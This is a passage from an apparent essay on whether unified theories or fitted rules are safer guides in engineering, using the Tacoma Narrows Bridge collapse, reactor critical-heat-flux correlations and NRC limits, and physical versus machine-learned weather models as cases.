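The Tacoma bridge shows how much difference the last term can make. Its main span was 2,800 feet long and weighed 5,700 pounds per foot, and its cables sagged 232 feet. The bridge's own weight therefore gave the two cables a combined pull of about 24 million pounds. Suppose traffic weighing 950 pounds per foot fills half the span. By the elastic theory, the trusses must resist a moment of about 116 million foot-pounds. By Melan's equation, a deck with no stiffness would sink about 4.5 feet, and the cables would then carry the load alone.

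The truss contributes less on longer bridges. If one bridge is twice as long as another but has the same truss, weight per foot and ratio of sag to span, its truss adds only an eighth as much to the cables' stiffness. Designers could therefore save a lot of steel. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer working for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, which had trusses 25 feet deep. The Williamsburg Bridge, finished six years earlier by the older method, had trusses 40 feet deep. Othmar Ammann then left out almost all the trussing on the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 with the longest span in the world.

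In 1933 Moisseiff extended the theory to wind blowing from the side. Engineers had assumed that the deck must resist this wind like a beam lying flat, which requires a wide deck. But when wind pushes the deck sideways, the hangers tilt and the deck's weight pulls it back, as with a pendulum. If a deck weighing 5,000 pounds per foot hangs 100 feet below the cables, it takes about 250 pounds per foot to push it five feet to the side. The cables therefore carry part of the wind load, and a heavy bridge can be narrower than the beam calculation suggests. The theory was now more unified, because it used the bridge's weight to explain its stiffness against both traffic and side winds.

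The theory dealt only with static loads. In Melan's equation v depends on the position along the deck but not on time, and Moisseiff treated wind as a steady sideways push. Real wind also pushes a deck up and down, and these forces change as the deck moves. If they add more energy in each cycle of movement than friction removes, the movement grows. If it grows by 2 per cent per cycle, it doubles in 35 cycles. Making the bridge strong enough for a steady wind does not prevent this, because the growth depends on the balance of energy rather than on the size of the initial push.

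### What builders had learned from failures

Builders had known for a century that wind could destroy suspension bridges. The Washington State transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* lists ten that collapsed or suffered serious wind damage between 1818 and 1889. One was Charles Ellet's bridge at Wheeling, West Virginia, which fell in 1854. A witness quoted by the engineer John Lienhard described it "lunging like a ship in a storm" and twisting before it crashed into the river.

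John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied such accidents and published a paper on them in 1841. His railway bridge at Niagara, opened in 1855, had a stiff double deck and extra guy cables. The Brooklyn Bridge had a deep deck and diagonal stays running down from the towers. Later builders turned this experience into rules about proportions. According to American Heritage, the usual rule for many years limited the main span to 150 times the depth of the stiffening truss. To judge width, builders could compare a proposed bridge with ones that had survived.

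| | Main span (feet) | Width (feet) | Depth of truss or girder (feet) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington (1931) | 3,500 | 106 | almost none | 33 | – |
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 47 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 31 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, first design | 2,600 | 39 | 25 | 67 | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows, as built (1940) | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 72 | 350 |

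Under the rule of 150, a span of 2,800 feet needs a truss almost 19 feet deep, more than twice the depth of the girders at Tacoma. But builders could not tell from the rule why the limit should be 150 rather than 120 or 200, or whether a heavier deck could have a shallower truss. By the late 1930s, designers had broken the rule on several famous bridges that were still standing. A builder who cited it against the Tacoma design would have had to explain why it mattered there when it had not seemed to matter in New York or San Francisco.

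### The decision in 1938

Clark Eldridge, an engineer in the state highway department, completed the first design in the spring of 1938 and estimated its cost at $11 million. His deck was already unusually narrow for its length, because traffic surveys justified only two lanes, but it had trusses 25 feet deep. The state asked the federal Public Works Administration for help. According to WSDOT's history, the agency agreed to pay 45 per cent if the state hired outside consultants, with Moisseiff to design everything above the piers. Moisseiff had told the agency that his changes would cut the cost to $7 million. The head of the agency later denied that it had expressed a preference for anyone. Eldridge said that Moisseiff and another firm had gone to Washington to win the commission, and Griggs thinks this was probably closer to the truth.

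Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders eight feet deep. He also lengthened the main span and reduced the sag of the cables from 260 feet to 232. For the same weight per foot, these changes increase the pull in the cables by about 30 per cent, and Moisseiff expected this to make up for much of the stiffness the trusses would have provided. He had advised on many of the country's largest suspension bridges, but this was the first for which he was the chief structural designer.

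Lacey Murrow, the state's highway director, asked three engineers to review the new plans. In their report of 31 August 1938, they wrote that they had not had time to check the stresses but had full confidence in Moisseiff. They acknowledged that a span 72 times the width was unprecedented and might seem excessive to people with no experience of suspension bridges. This did not concern them, because they believed the deflection theory had "proven beyond doubt" that stress did not limit how narrow a bridge could be. In their view, the only limit was how far the deck could move sideways before drivers became uncomfortable or afraid. They applied the same reasoning to the shallow girders and cited the George Washington Bridge, which had no stiffening truss. They even thought the span could be considerably longer without a wider deck.

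Theodore Condron reviewed the design for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal body lending the rest of the money. Tacoma's News Tribune (1940) identified him as the corporation's consulting engineer. Condron was uneasy about how narrow the bridge was for its length, and he recommended that the authorities seriously consider widening it before they awarded the contract, if they could do so at reasonable cost. But he also wrote that he did not claim to be qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge, and he conceded that this one was "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness". The state's bridge authority took that as sufficient and adopted Moisseiff's design over Eldridge's objections.

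Condron had correctly seen the bridge's departure from precedent as a warning sign, but he had no calculation to set against Moisseiff's. The three reviewers could explain why precedent did not matter. Their explanation was correct for a steady wind, which made it easy to dismiss his concern as unfamiliarity with the theory. The $4 million saving must also have influenced the engineers, and the theory gave them a respectable reason to choose the cheaper, slender design.

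### Four months of warnings

The deck moved in the wind during construction, and Moisseiff assured the contractors that this was not a problem. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's engineer at the site, reported faults in the design and refused to recommend that the agency accept the bridge. According to WSDOT, the agency accepted it anyway and dismissed him in January 1941, two weeks after newspapers reported the story. After the bridge opened, drivers saw cars ahead of them disappear behind waves in the roadway. Moisseiff told the authority that the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and another of his bridges, in Maine, moved similarly, though less.

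Even Eldridge said that the movement was harmless. A newspaper reported his argument that the main span was designed to rise and fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed, so a bounce of four feet could not strain it. This reasoning is sound for a deck that moves slowly to a new position and stays there, but it does not apply to one that keeps moving and may gain energy from the wind. Eldridge had designed a stiffer bridge, but he judged the movement of this one by reasoning from static loads, as Moisseiff had.

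The authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, to find a way to reduce the movement. He tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel. Meanwhile, the authority installed hydraulic buffers at the towers and ties between the cables and the deck. Cables that anchored the side spans to the ground snapped in the first windstorm. Farquharson recommended drilling holes in the girders or fitting them with rounded shields to keep the wind off their flat sides. The authority ordered steel for the shields in early November.

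On 7 November, Farquharson was filming the bridge in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Griggs (2022, part 2) says that the deck was rising and falling about three feet, 38 times a minute, when the motion suddenly changed. The deck began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting up to 45 degrees one way and then the other. The three people on it crawled to safety. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water. The wind was not especially strong. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a wind of 42 miles an hour exerts less than a fifth of the force that a bridge built to withstand 100 miles an hour can bear.

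### The inquiry and the wind-tunnel tests

The federal government appointed Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and the bridge engineer Glenn Woodruff to investigate, and they published *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* in March 1941. Ammann had an interest in the outcome, since he had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge with Moisseiff as his consultant. The board's first conclusion was that the Tacoma bridge had been well designed to resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind. Excessive oscillation had destroyed it. The bridge was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy, and nobody had realised that the forces that had wrecked small suspension bridges could affect such a large one. The board also drew the general lesson that criteria for stiffness against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

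The board was less certain about the mechanism. It thought turbulence had probably caused the up-and-down waves. A clamp on the north cable then slipped, which probably started the twisting, and in a strong wind the twisting tended to grow once it had begun. Engineers have since proposed several explanations, most recently torsional flutter, in which the twisting changes the air flow in a way that increases the twisting. According to Griggs, all the explanations include the bridge's length, shallow girders, narrow deck and low weight as contributing factors. Two of these were proportions that the old rules had governed, although the people who wrote the rules had no theory of flutter.

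By October 1941 the state had a replacement design that, according to WSDOT, roughly resembled Eldridge's. This time engineers tested designs in a wind tunnel at the University of Washington instead of assuming that the older proportions were enough. The tests showed them more about why the first bridge had failed and how to avoid another failure. The new bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses (25 feet deep according to WSDOT, 33 according to Griggs) instead of solid girders, and weighs about 50% more per foot than the first. It also has steel gratings in the deck to let air through and hydraulic dampers to absorb energy. Wind has not damaged it, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE).

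### Which of them was more accurate

For static loads, the deflection theory was more accurate than the elastic theory, and both were more accurate than the builders' rules. A rule that the span should be at most 150 times the depth, for example, does not predict how far a deck will sink under a line of lorries. The inquiry's first conclusion, that the bridge carried its own weight and its traffic as the designers had calculated, supports the theory for these loads. By the usual tests of accuracy, the unified theory was much better than the separate rules, so the case is not a simple example of a unified theory that fits its data worse than a patchwork.

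The order changes if the question is whether a bridge will remain safe in the wind. The deflection theory gave no warning about the Tacoma bridge, whereas the rule of 150 clearly ruled it out. But the rule would also have ruled out three other bridges in the table. It was partly right about the Bronx-Whitestone, which moved in the wind and later needed a stiffening truss, but the George Washington and Golden Gate bridges stayed up. The rule was therefore cautious rather than accurate, and four bridges are far too few to estimate its error rate.

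Caution may still be worth the extra money. On the 1938 estimates, Moisseiff's design saved $4 million. If the state had to pay $11 million for Eldridge's bridge after a collapse, then on construction costs alone the slender bridge could have been a reasonable gamble as long as the chance of collapse was below 4/11, or 36 per cent. But no responsible engineer would accept such a risk to the people crossing, and their safety can make a rule with many false alarms better than a theory with none. The comparison also makes the choice look starker than it was, since Condron had asked only for a wider deck.

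The reviewers' confidence shows how unification can mislead. Under the extended theory, evidence that the cables' pull stiffened a bridge against traffic also supported the claim that it would stiffen the bridge against side winds. That inference was reasonable for static loads and would have counted as unification by Myrvold's measure. But no number of successful predictions about static loads could test whether the wind would make the deck move, because the equations had no term for that effect. Even Maxwell's driver, who trusts a bridge because an accepted theory implies that it will stand, needs some assurance that the theory covers the ways it could fall.

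A more unified theory might have prevented the disaster. Moisseiff's deflection theory covered different spans and static loads, but it treated bridges separately from air flow. Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem when wings fluttered, and Theodore Theodorsen had published a mathematical theory of it in 1935. The Peninsula Daily News quoted Russell Cone, a consulting engineer who studied the collapse, as saying that the deck had behaved like an aeroplane wing. The laws of motion apply to wings and bridges alike, so a theory that combined the bridge's structure with the air flowing round it would have covered more phenomena, and Moisseiff could have used it to foresee the danger.

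### Petroski's reading and the question of scope

The engineer Henry Petroski blamed the failure on the way designers learned from success. In *Design as Obviating Failure*, he argued that designing something means anticipating and preventing the ways it could fail. Roebling had done this by studying fallen bridges. As his bridges and others like them survived, later designers concluded that they were stronger than necessary and began to use less material. But while a collapse reveals at least one danger that the next design has to deal with, a bridge's survival doesn't show which features saved it or how much of each it needed. In an article published by NASA (2013), Petroski also warned that a success may be partly due to luck.

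The reviewers should therefore not have relied so heavily on the George Washington Bridge. It had survived without a truss because its eight-lane deck was heavy enough for its inertia to resist the wind, and Tacoma's two-lane deck was too light to do the same. The reviewers inferred from one shared feature, the lack of a deep truss, that the Tacoma bridge would behave like the George Washington. In *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Design Paradigms*, Petroski added that confidence in analysis and a taste for slender bridges had led some designers to forget that the original proportions were meant to prevent failure in the wind.

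Petroski's broader historical claim has weaker support. Another chapter, *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs*, reports a 1977 thesis in which P. G. Sibly examined several large metal bridges that failed. Each failure came at a time when spans were growing, bridges were becoming more slender, engineers were more confident in their analysis, or safety factors were falling. But the same trends produced the Golden Gate Bridge. To judge how much danger these trends signal, one would have to count the bridges that survived as well as those that fell, just as a fair record of unified theories would have to include the failures. Petroski's advice is more useful for raising questions than for estimating risk. A reviewer who had read about Wheeling would have had reason to ask what would stop the Tacoma Narrows deck from twisting, even without knowing how likely it was to twist.

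One reply to Petroski is that the theory was sound but Moisseiff applied it outside its scope. Griggs says Moisseiff extended it far beyond what he or other engineers had done before, and so encountered aerodynamic forces that had not mattered on wider, deeper and heavier bridges. This is right as a diagnosis. Engineers did not have to abandon Melan's equation after 1940, because it still described how cables and decks share a static load.

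The reply would have been less helpful to someone deciding in 1938. Melan's equation gives an answer for any span and any depth of girder, without indicating when wind has become the main danger. The three reviewers thought they were working within the theory's scope, and only someone who already suspected the missing forces could have corrected them. The old rules explained nothing, but they were useful here because they recorded roughly which proportions had survived, and therefore where the forces the theory omitted had so far been manageable. A ratio of 350 did not prove that the bridge would fall, but it meant that experience with earlier bridges no longer justified ignoring those forces.

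Engineers could have responded by making the deck stiffer than the theory required, or by testing a model before construction. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright treats both as normal ways of coping with the limits of theory. Ammann, however, wrote that structures of a new size raise problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, so engineers must rely on judgment and accept some failures in order to make progress. That is too generous to the designers of this bridge, who had a record of earlier wind failures and a written warning about the width. Farquharson later showed that a wind tunnel could reveal useful changes, but the bridge had been open to traffic for four months by the time the authority ordered the steel for his shields.

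## Reactor cooling limits: fitted formulas without a unified theory

The engineers at Tacoma trusted a general theory that left out the forces that destroyed their bridge. Engineers who design cooling for nuclear reactors have no general theory of one of the main failures they must prevent, in which boiling water suddenly stops cooling the fuel. They rely instead on separate formulas fitted to experiments, many of them valid for only one design of fuel. People who live near reactors have depended on these formulas for their safety for more than half a century.

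### How boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod

Most power reactors hold their fuel in thin metal rods, with water flowing up between them. The heat flux is the heat that leaves each square metre of a rod's surface per second. Water that boils on the surface removes heat very effectively, because each bubble that breaks away makes room for cooler water. But at a high enough heat flux, called the critical heat flux, vapour keeps the water from reaching the metal.

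The fuel keeps producing heat at the same rate, so the rod gets hotter until the heat can escape through the vapour. Suppose a rod gives off a million watts per square metre, and boiling removes 100,000 watts per square metre for each degree the surface is hotter than the water. The surface then needs to be only 10 degrees hotter. If vapour cuts the 100,000 watts to 2,000, the difference has to be 500 degrees. At such temperatures the cladding may weaken or melt. This metal tube around the fuel is the first barrier that keeps radioactive material out of the water.

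*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) summarises what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned from forty years of reviewing predictions of this transition. In a pressurised water reactor, where the coolant is mostly liquid, the transition occurs when a layer of vapour spreads over the rod. Kaizer and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the cause, although crowded bubbles probably block the liquid from reaching the rod. In a boiling water reactor, steam fills most of the channel and a thin film of water cools the rod, so the danger is that the film dries out.

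Some researchers have built mechanistic models, which calculate the critical heat flux from a description of the process. For a boiling water reactor, such a model can follow the film of water up the rod:

change in film flow = droplets deposited − droplets torn off − water evaporated

The rod dries out where the film flow reaches zero. Conservation of energy gives the evaporation rate, but modellers take the other two rates largely from experiments. For pressurised water reactors, modellers disagree even on the process. Some calculate when bubbles crowd too closely for water to pass between them, and others when a thin layer of liquid trapped under the vapour boils away.

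A complete theory would have to predict from the laws of fluid motion how bubbles form at microscopic pits in the metal, grow and collide. It would also have to cover the spacers, the metal grids that hold the rods apart and stir the water. Kaizer and colleagues think spacer design arguably affects the critical heat flux more than anything else does, yet the computer programs used for safety analysis do not simulate this effect directly.

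### Correlations and the look-up table

Without such a theory, engineers use correlations, which are formulas fitted to test data and valid only within a stated range. One of the best known is W-3, which L. S. Tong published in 1967. It predicts the critical heat flux from the pressure, the flow, the size of the channel, the temperature of the incoming water and the steam quality x, which is the share of the flow's mass that is steam. The formula is a product of five factors, one of which is

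1.157 − 0.869x

Tong chose these two numbers, and more than a dozen others, because they fitted the test data. W-3 covers qualities from −0.15 to 0.15, where a negative value means the water is below its boiling point. It therefore doesn't cover the steam-rich flow in which a rod in a boiling water reactor dries out.

Fuel manufacturers have since developed many correlations for their own products. Kaizer and colleagues list 22 industry reports, dated from 1970 to 2016, on correlations for pressurised water reactors alone. Some correlations differ only because the fuel has a new spacer. For example, Westinghouse's WRB-2M of 1999 adapts its earlier WRB-2 to fuel with modified mixing vanes, the small fins that make the water swirl.

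The 2006 look-up table of Groeneveld and colleagues is much broader. It gives the critical heat flux in a tube 8 millimetres wide for thousands of combinations of pressure, flow and quality. The user interpolates between the entries and corrects for the width of the channel. The table is based on nearly 25,000 measurements from sixty years of experiments in tubes. It has very large scope but no unification, since its value for one combination of conditions does not follow from its value for a distant one.

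### What happens when engineers move from tubes to fuel

Experimenters took most of the available measurements in single tubes, because tubes are cheap to heat and easy to describe. Reactor fuel comes in bundles of rods, where water also mixes sideways between channels. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) checked how well nine methods predicted the results of 4,863 tests on bundles of 9, 16 and 25 rods. The methods were W-3, the look-up table, an older correlation for tubes by R. W. Bowring, and six neural networks trained only on tubes. Some of the networks predict the critical heat flux directly, while others predict the error of an older method and correct it. Half of the networks use the heated length of the channel, and the others use only conditions at the point in question.

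| | Median error in tubes | Median error in bundles | Share of bundle predictions wrong by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-3 | – | 24.5% | 49% |
| Bowring | 32.5% | 36.9% | 65% |
| Look-up table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Table corrected by a network, with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |
| Table corrected by a network, without heated length | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Network alone, with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |

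The network that did best in tubes came fifth of the nine methods in bundles, where it was hardly better than the table it was meant to correct. Anyone who had chosen a method by its accuracy in tubes would have picked the wrong one for a reactor. The heated length may matter differently in a bundle, but that can't fully explain the result, because the network that worked without the table also used the heated length and had the lowest average error of all the methods in bundles.

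The bundles were a severe test because a third of them had wider channels, by the networks' measure of width, than any tube in the training data. When Furlong and colleagues considered the inputs together, only about half of the bundle conditions lay within the region covered by the tube data, or about a third if heated length was included. Most of the networks still beat the older methods, so a fitted model can be useful somewhat beyond its data. All nine methods tended to underestimate the critical heat flux, which is safer than overestimating it.

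The comparison is slightly unfair to W-3, because the tests include fuel for boiling water reactors and some probably fall outside W-3's range. About half of the tests used bundles of 9 or 16 rods, which the NRC's reviewers now consider too small to represent reactor fuel, because the unheated outer wall affects too much of the water. The networks' advantage was smaller in the 25-rod bundles alone, where the best network had a median error of 15.4 per cent and the look-up table 19.8 per cent.

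### The Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has organised a wider comparison of learned models. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. The participants trained their models on the tube measurements behind the look-up table, then predicted 560 further measurements without seeing them. About 250 of these lay outside the range of the training data.

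On the original database, the best models had errors three to five times smaller than those of the look-up table. On new measurements within the same range, their errors were two to three times smaller. The widest tubes in the training data were 16 millimetres across, and in wider tubes the advantage shrank to a factor of two at most. The remaining tests used very fast flows, above 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second, which the table does not cover, so the organisers had no baseline for the models.

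Accuracy fell considerably outside the training range, as the organisers had expected. In the wide tubes, it fell more for neural networks than for models based on decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A decision tree's prediction stops changing with tube width beyond the widest tube in its training data. This may have kept the errors moderate, but there is no physical reason for the critical heat flux to stay constant beyond that width.

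The organisers also varied one quantity at a time while holding the others fixed. The models mostly gave similar curves where measurements existed, but the curves spread widely where there were none, even at values within the overall range of the data. Such disagreement can warn an engineer that a prediction is unsupported, but agreement is less reassuring because all the models were trained on the same measurements and may make the same errors where data are missing.

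NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* has scheduled the full report on this phase for the end of 2026. A second phase began with a meeting in May 2026. Its participants will have to estimate the uncertainty of their predictions and adapt models trained on simple tubes to ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes. Results are due in September 2027, and work on rod bundles will follow.

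### From a prediction to a safety limit

A reactor operator needs to know how close the fuel is to the critical heat flux. For pressurised water reactors, engineers express this as the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (nucleate boiling is the normal, bubbling kind):

ratio = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

A computer program calculates the flow between the rods and applies the correlation at every point. In an example from Kaizer and colleagues, a bundle of 25 rods has 36 channels and 48 levels, which makes 1,728 predictions, and only the lowest ratio counts. If the correlation were perfect, any ratio above 1 would be safe.

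Because no correlation is perfect, the NRC's guidance for pressurised water reactors sets a standard of 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod will not reach the transition. This applies to normal operation and to mishaps expected during a plant's lifetime. For boiling water reactors, the usual requirement is that at least 99.9 per cent of the rods avoid the transition.

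To turn the 95 per cent requirement into a number, engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one in each test. Suppose that these values average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.086, and follow the normal curve. If engineers knew the average and the spread exactly, 95 per cent of future values would lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the average. But they have estimated both from a limited number of tests, so they use a somewhat larger tolerance factor, say 1.7:

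1 − 1.7 × 0.086 ≈ 0.854

limit = 1 / 0.854 ≈ 1.17

The hottest rod must therefore stay at a ratio of 1.17 or more. At exactly 1.17, it would reach the transition only if the true critical heat flux were less than 85.4 per cent of the predicted value.

A factor of 1.7 is appropriate for about two thousand tests. With 30 tests it would be 2.22, and the limit would rise to 1.24. A less accurate correlation also raises the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.136 and a factor of 1.7, the limit would be 1.30, and the maximum heat the reactor could produce at its hottest point would fall by about 10 per cent for the same prediction. The regulator can accept an inaccurate correlation as long as the operator reduces the reactor's power enough. A unified theory of boiling would also get its limit from the spread of its errors.

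A 5 per cent chance of failure is less risky than it may sound for a nuclear reactor, because it applies to the hottest rod when it is right at the limit, and reaching the critical heat flux does not always damage the cladding. With more heat-resistant fuels in development, engineers are discussing whether to instead limit how hot the cladding gets and for how long. Moon, Allar and Pacheco Duarte, in *Investigating Post-CHF Heat Transfer Behavior During Dryout and Rewet Cycles*, caution that this would first require better predictions of how rods lose heat after the transition, because current predictions are still very uncertain.

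The overall average can also hide a dangerous group of cases. Suppose that the flow is slow in one test in twenty, and that the correlation predicts too high a value for these tests, so that their measured-to-predicted values average 0.9 instead of 1.0. The average for all tests would still be 0.995. But with the same spread, a rod in slow flow at a ratio of 1.17 would have about a 30 per cent chance of reaching the transition. The NRC's reviewers therefore look for groups of conditions in which a correlation predicts too high a value, and for regions with few tests.

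### What the NRC asks before a correlation is used on new fuel

Kaizer and colleagues compare approving a correlation to deciding whether a bridge is safe. A commuter may drive across without thinking about it, but someone moving an oversized load needs much better evidence. Before approving a correlation, the reviewer must be satisfied with the experiments, how the developers built the formula, and the tests of its predictions.

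The experiments use electrically heated rods instead of fuel. Technicians slowly raise the power until a sensor in one of the rods shows a sudden jump in temperature, typically 11 to 28 degrees Celsius in less than a second. The reviewers expect the vast majority of the test bundle's parts to have the same dimensions as the real fuel, within manufacturing tolerances. For a pressurised water reactor, they normally expect the test spacers to be identical to the real ones, except for holding fewer rods. Even a small change to a spacer can greatly alter the flow, and it is hard to show that a substitute will give safe results under all conditions.

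The heating in the tests must also resemble that in a reactor. A fuel rod can produce heat in almost any pattern along its length, but experimenters usually test only about three patterns because each requires a new set of rods. Developers can make a stronger case by fitting the correlation to tests with one pattern and then predicting the results for another. Like the river engineer, who set aside ten years of records, they hold back data for testing, but their data come from different conditions than those used for fitting.

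Reviewers also check smaller details. Some heat escapes through the walls of the test equipment, and if nobody allows for it, the measured critical heat flux will be too high. The laboratory has to compare its results with an outside source, preferably measurements from another trustworthy laboratory. Since a correlation takes its inputs from a computer program, developers who switch to a different program have to repeat the whole validation. Even then, the correlation applies only within the range of the tests that validated it.

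### Theories chosen for the job

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, defend this practical way of choosing theories. They argue that people accept a theory for a particular purpose, and that it only has to be right about the facts that purpose depends on. Someone who wants to slice bread has no reason to buy a Swiss Army knife, which costs more and cuts bread less well. They call a theory "empirically adequate" if most of its claims about observable matters, or the central ones, are roughly correct. This standard is weaker than van Fraassen's, but they still consider it too strict.

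Under the NRC's method, a correlation has to predict whether a bundle will reach the critical heat flux, but Kaizer and colleagues say it need not predict where. In a test, the predicted location may be some way from the sensor that first registered the temperature jump. The reviewers accept this because the aim in a reactor is to keep the transition from happening anywhere.

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright also claim that a unifying theory will generally be far less accurate than the laws it unifies. They draw on Nancy Cartwright's 1980 paper *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, which argues that the details of a planet's motion do not simply follow from the laws of mechanics. Physicists start from those laws but distort them during the derivation with corrections based on experience and knowledge from other fields. The unified theory may still give the best picture of the whole, even though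 it leaves out details.

This is doubtful as a general rule, since Newton's theory predicted the planets' motions far better than Kepler's rules, which it unified. Most of the many corrections astronomers added were for the pulls of other planets, which they could calculate from the theory itself. The claim is more plausible for subjects in which the calculation is too difficult. Boiling is one of these, but it cannot settle the matter because there is no unified theory of the critical heat flux to compare with the correlations.

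Cartwright went further in *The Dappled World* (1999), which suggests that nature itself may follow a patchwork of laws. Each law holds in certain arrangements, many of which people built for the purpose, and perhaps no law covers everything. Her best-known example, taken from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote blown about in a Vienna square. Mechanics has no workable model of the wind's effect on the note, so Cartwright sees no reason to believe mechanics alone governs where it lands.

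Her critics can reply that a law may hold even where no one can calculate with it. Water presumably obeys the same laws of motion just before and just after vapour covers a fuel rod, whether or not anyone can use them to predict the change. Engineers don't have to settle this dispute, because whether nature is unified or a patchwork, they need evidence that a formula fitted to one spacer will work for another.

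Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright advise people to "check, check, and double check" when lives are at stake. They think it is safer, and morally better, to rely on predictions in familiar situations, build prototypes and leave a margin for error than to trust whatever follows from a well-confirmed theory. The NRC takes a similar approach, requiring tests on realistic bundles, a limit above 1 and a restricted range of use. The Tacoma collapse also supports their advice.

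### Douglas's minimum and the conditions nobody can test

Heather Douglas treats empirical adequacy and internal consistency as minimum requirements for any theory. In *The Value of Cognitive Values* (2013), she allows scientists to work with a theory that falls short if they admit it is inadequate and correct it as quickly as possible. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright find this odd given her work on inductive risk. If the consequences of error matter, they argue, people should also consider the resources needed to correct errors that will never affect a decision.

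They are right that a regulator can accept a useful correlation before it also predicts where the transition occurs. But errors that seem irrelevant can matter later, since a prediction is sometimes correct only because two errors cancel. Furlong and colleagues discuss two values of the coefficient for how strongly water mixes between neighbouring channels. The compilers of the bundle data recommended 0.02 in 1982 because it gave the best results with their correlation, while a calibration for one type of 25-rod bundle gave 0.0044. The higher value may partly have made up for faults elsewhere in the calculation, and someone who kept it but replaced the correlation could lose that benefit without noticing.

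Douglas's demand that scientists correct known errors would help here. So does the NRC's rule about repeating the validation when the computer program changes, the kind of check Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright favour. But the people who wrote that rule had to know that errors in the correlation and the program might mask each other. To decide which checks to make, engineers need some understanding of more than the one prediction they want to use.

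A more serious objection is that some checks are impossible. Suárez (2005), in *The semantic view, empirical adequacy, and application*, argues that people often apply theories to phenomena that provide no evidence for them. This happens even in reactor safety, where testing is extensive. A full fuel assembly for a pressurised water reactor may have 17 rows of 17 positions, and heating all of it in a laboratory would take too much power, so experimenters test bundles of 25 or 36 rods. They also raise the power slowly in most tests, although the correlation must also work when reactor conditions change quickly. Engineers have long considered slow tests cautious, and they often run a few rapid ones to confirm this.

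To get from the small bundle to the full assembly, engineers use a computer program based on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. These laws apply to every channel in both, so the program can calculate the flow around each rod in the reactor, and the correlation then predicts the critical heat flux from that flow. Without this unified theory, engineers could infer little about the other positions from the tests on 25 rods. The theory is not enough by itself, because the program also uses fitted formulas for friction and mixing, but it gives engineers a reason to extend the test results, which the results alone would not. Relying on checks and relying on theory are therefore less separate than Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright suggest.

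Reactor engineers can also largely choose the conditions in which their formulas are used, whereas the designer of a spillway cannot prevent a flood larger than any on record. If a correlation is valid only above a certain flow, the operator can reduce power or shut the reactor down before the flow drops below it. This is much of why a set of separate formulas can be safe without a theory of what happens between or beyond them. The approach works less well in an accident that drains water from the reactor, when pressure and flow may fall far outside the normal range. For those accidents, engineers typically use separate, conservative low-pressure models, which need not be specific to one fuel design.

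## Weather forecasting: learned models, physical models and record extremes

Unlike reactor engineers, weather forecasters cannot choose the conditions in which people rely on their predictions. People need warnings most when a storm or heatwave is worse than any on record. Forecasters can now use physical models, which calculate the weather from the laws of motion and heat, or learned models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. The learned models are usually more accurate on average, but researchers disagree about whether they are also more accurate for record-breaking weather.

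### How the two kinds of model work

A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each box a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A computer uses equations for the motion of air and the conservation of mass, heat and moisture to calculate what these values will be a few minutes later. It repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (Northcott, 2017) describes the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services. At the time, the model used boxes 20 kilometres wide, stacked in 91 layers, and more than 10 million observations a day.

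Small errors in the starting values can grow into large ones, so ECMWF runs the model about 50 times, with slightly different starting values and small random changes to the model. Forecasters call these runs an ensemble. If a town exceeds 35 degrees in 15 of 50 runs, forecasters can give that outcome a 30 per cent probability.

The core of a physical model is highly unified, because the same equations of motion cover sea breezes, hurricanes and winter storms. But the model also has fitted parts, because processes in clouds, soil and leaves are too small for the grid. Northcott's best example is the drag that mountains exert on the wind. When modellers made one height in the drag term more realistic, the model got the winds wrong in some regions. They then doubled that height, which was less realistic but improved the predictions. They also tried adding the exchange of heat between ocean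 and air, but dropped it because the results got slightly worse. According to ECMWF, a later upgrade does couple air, ocean and sea ice when it estimates the starting values.

Physical models are unified only to a degree, because modellers still tune some of the numbers in them. Slides by Haiden (2026) describe tuning a number that controls how readily plants lose water, which affects how much evaporation cools the ground. The change substantially improved temperature forecasts, and ECMWF plans to adopt it.

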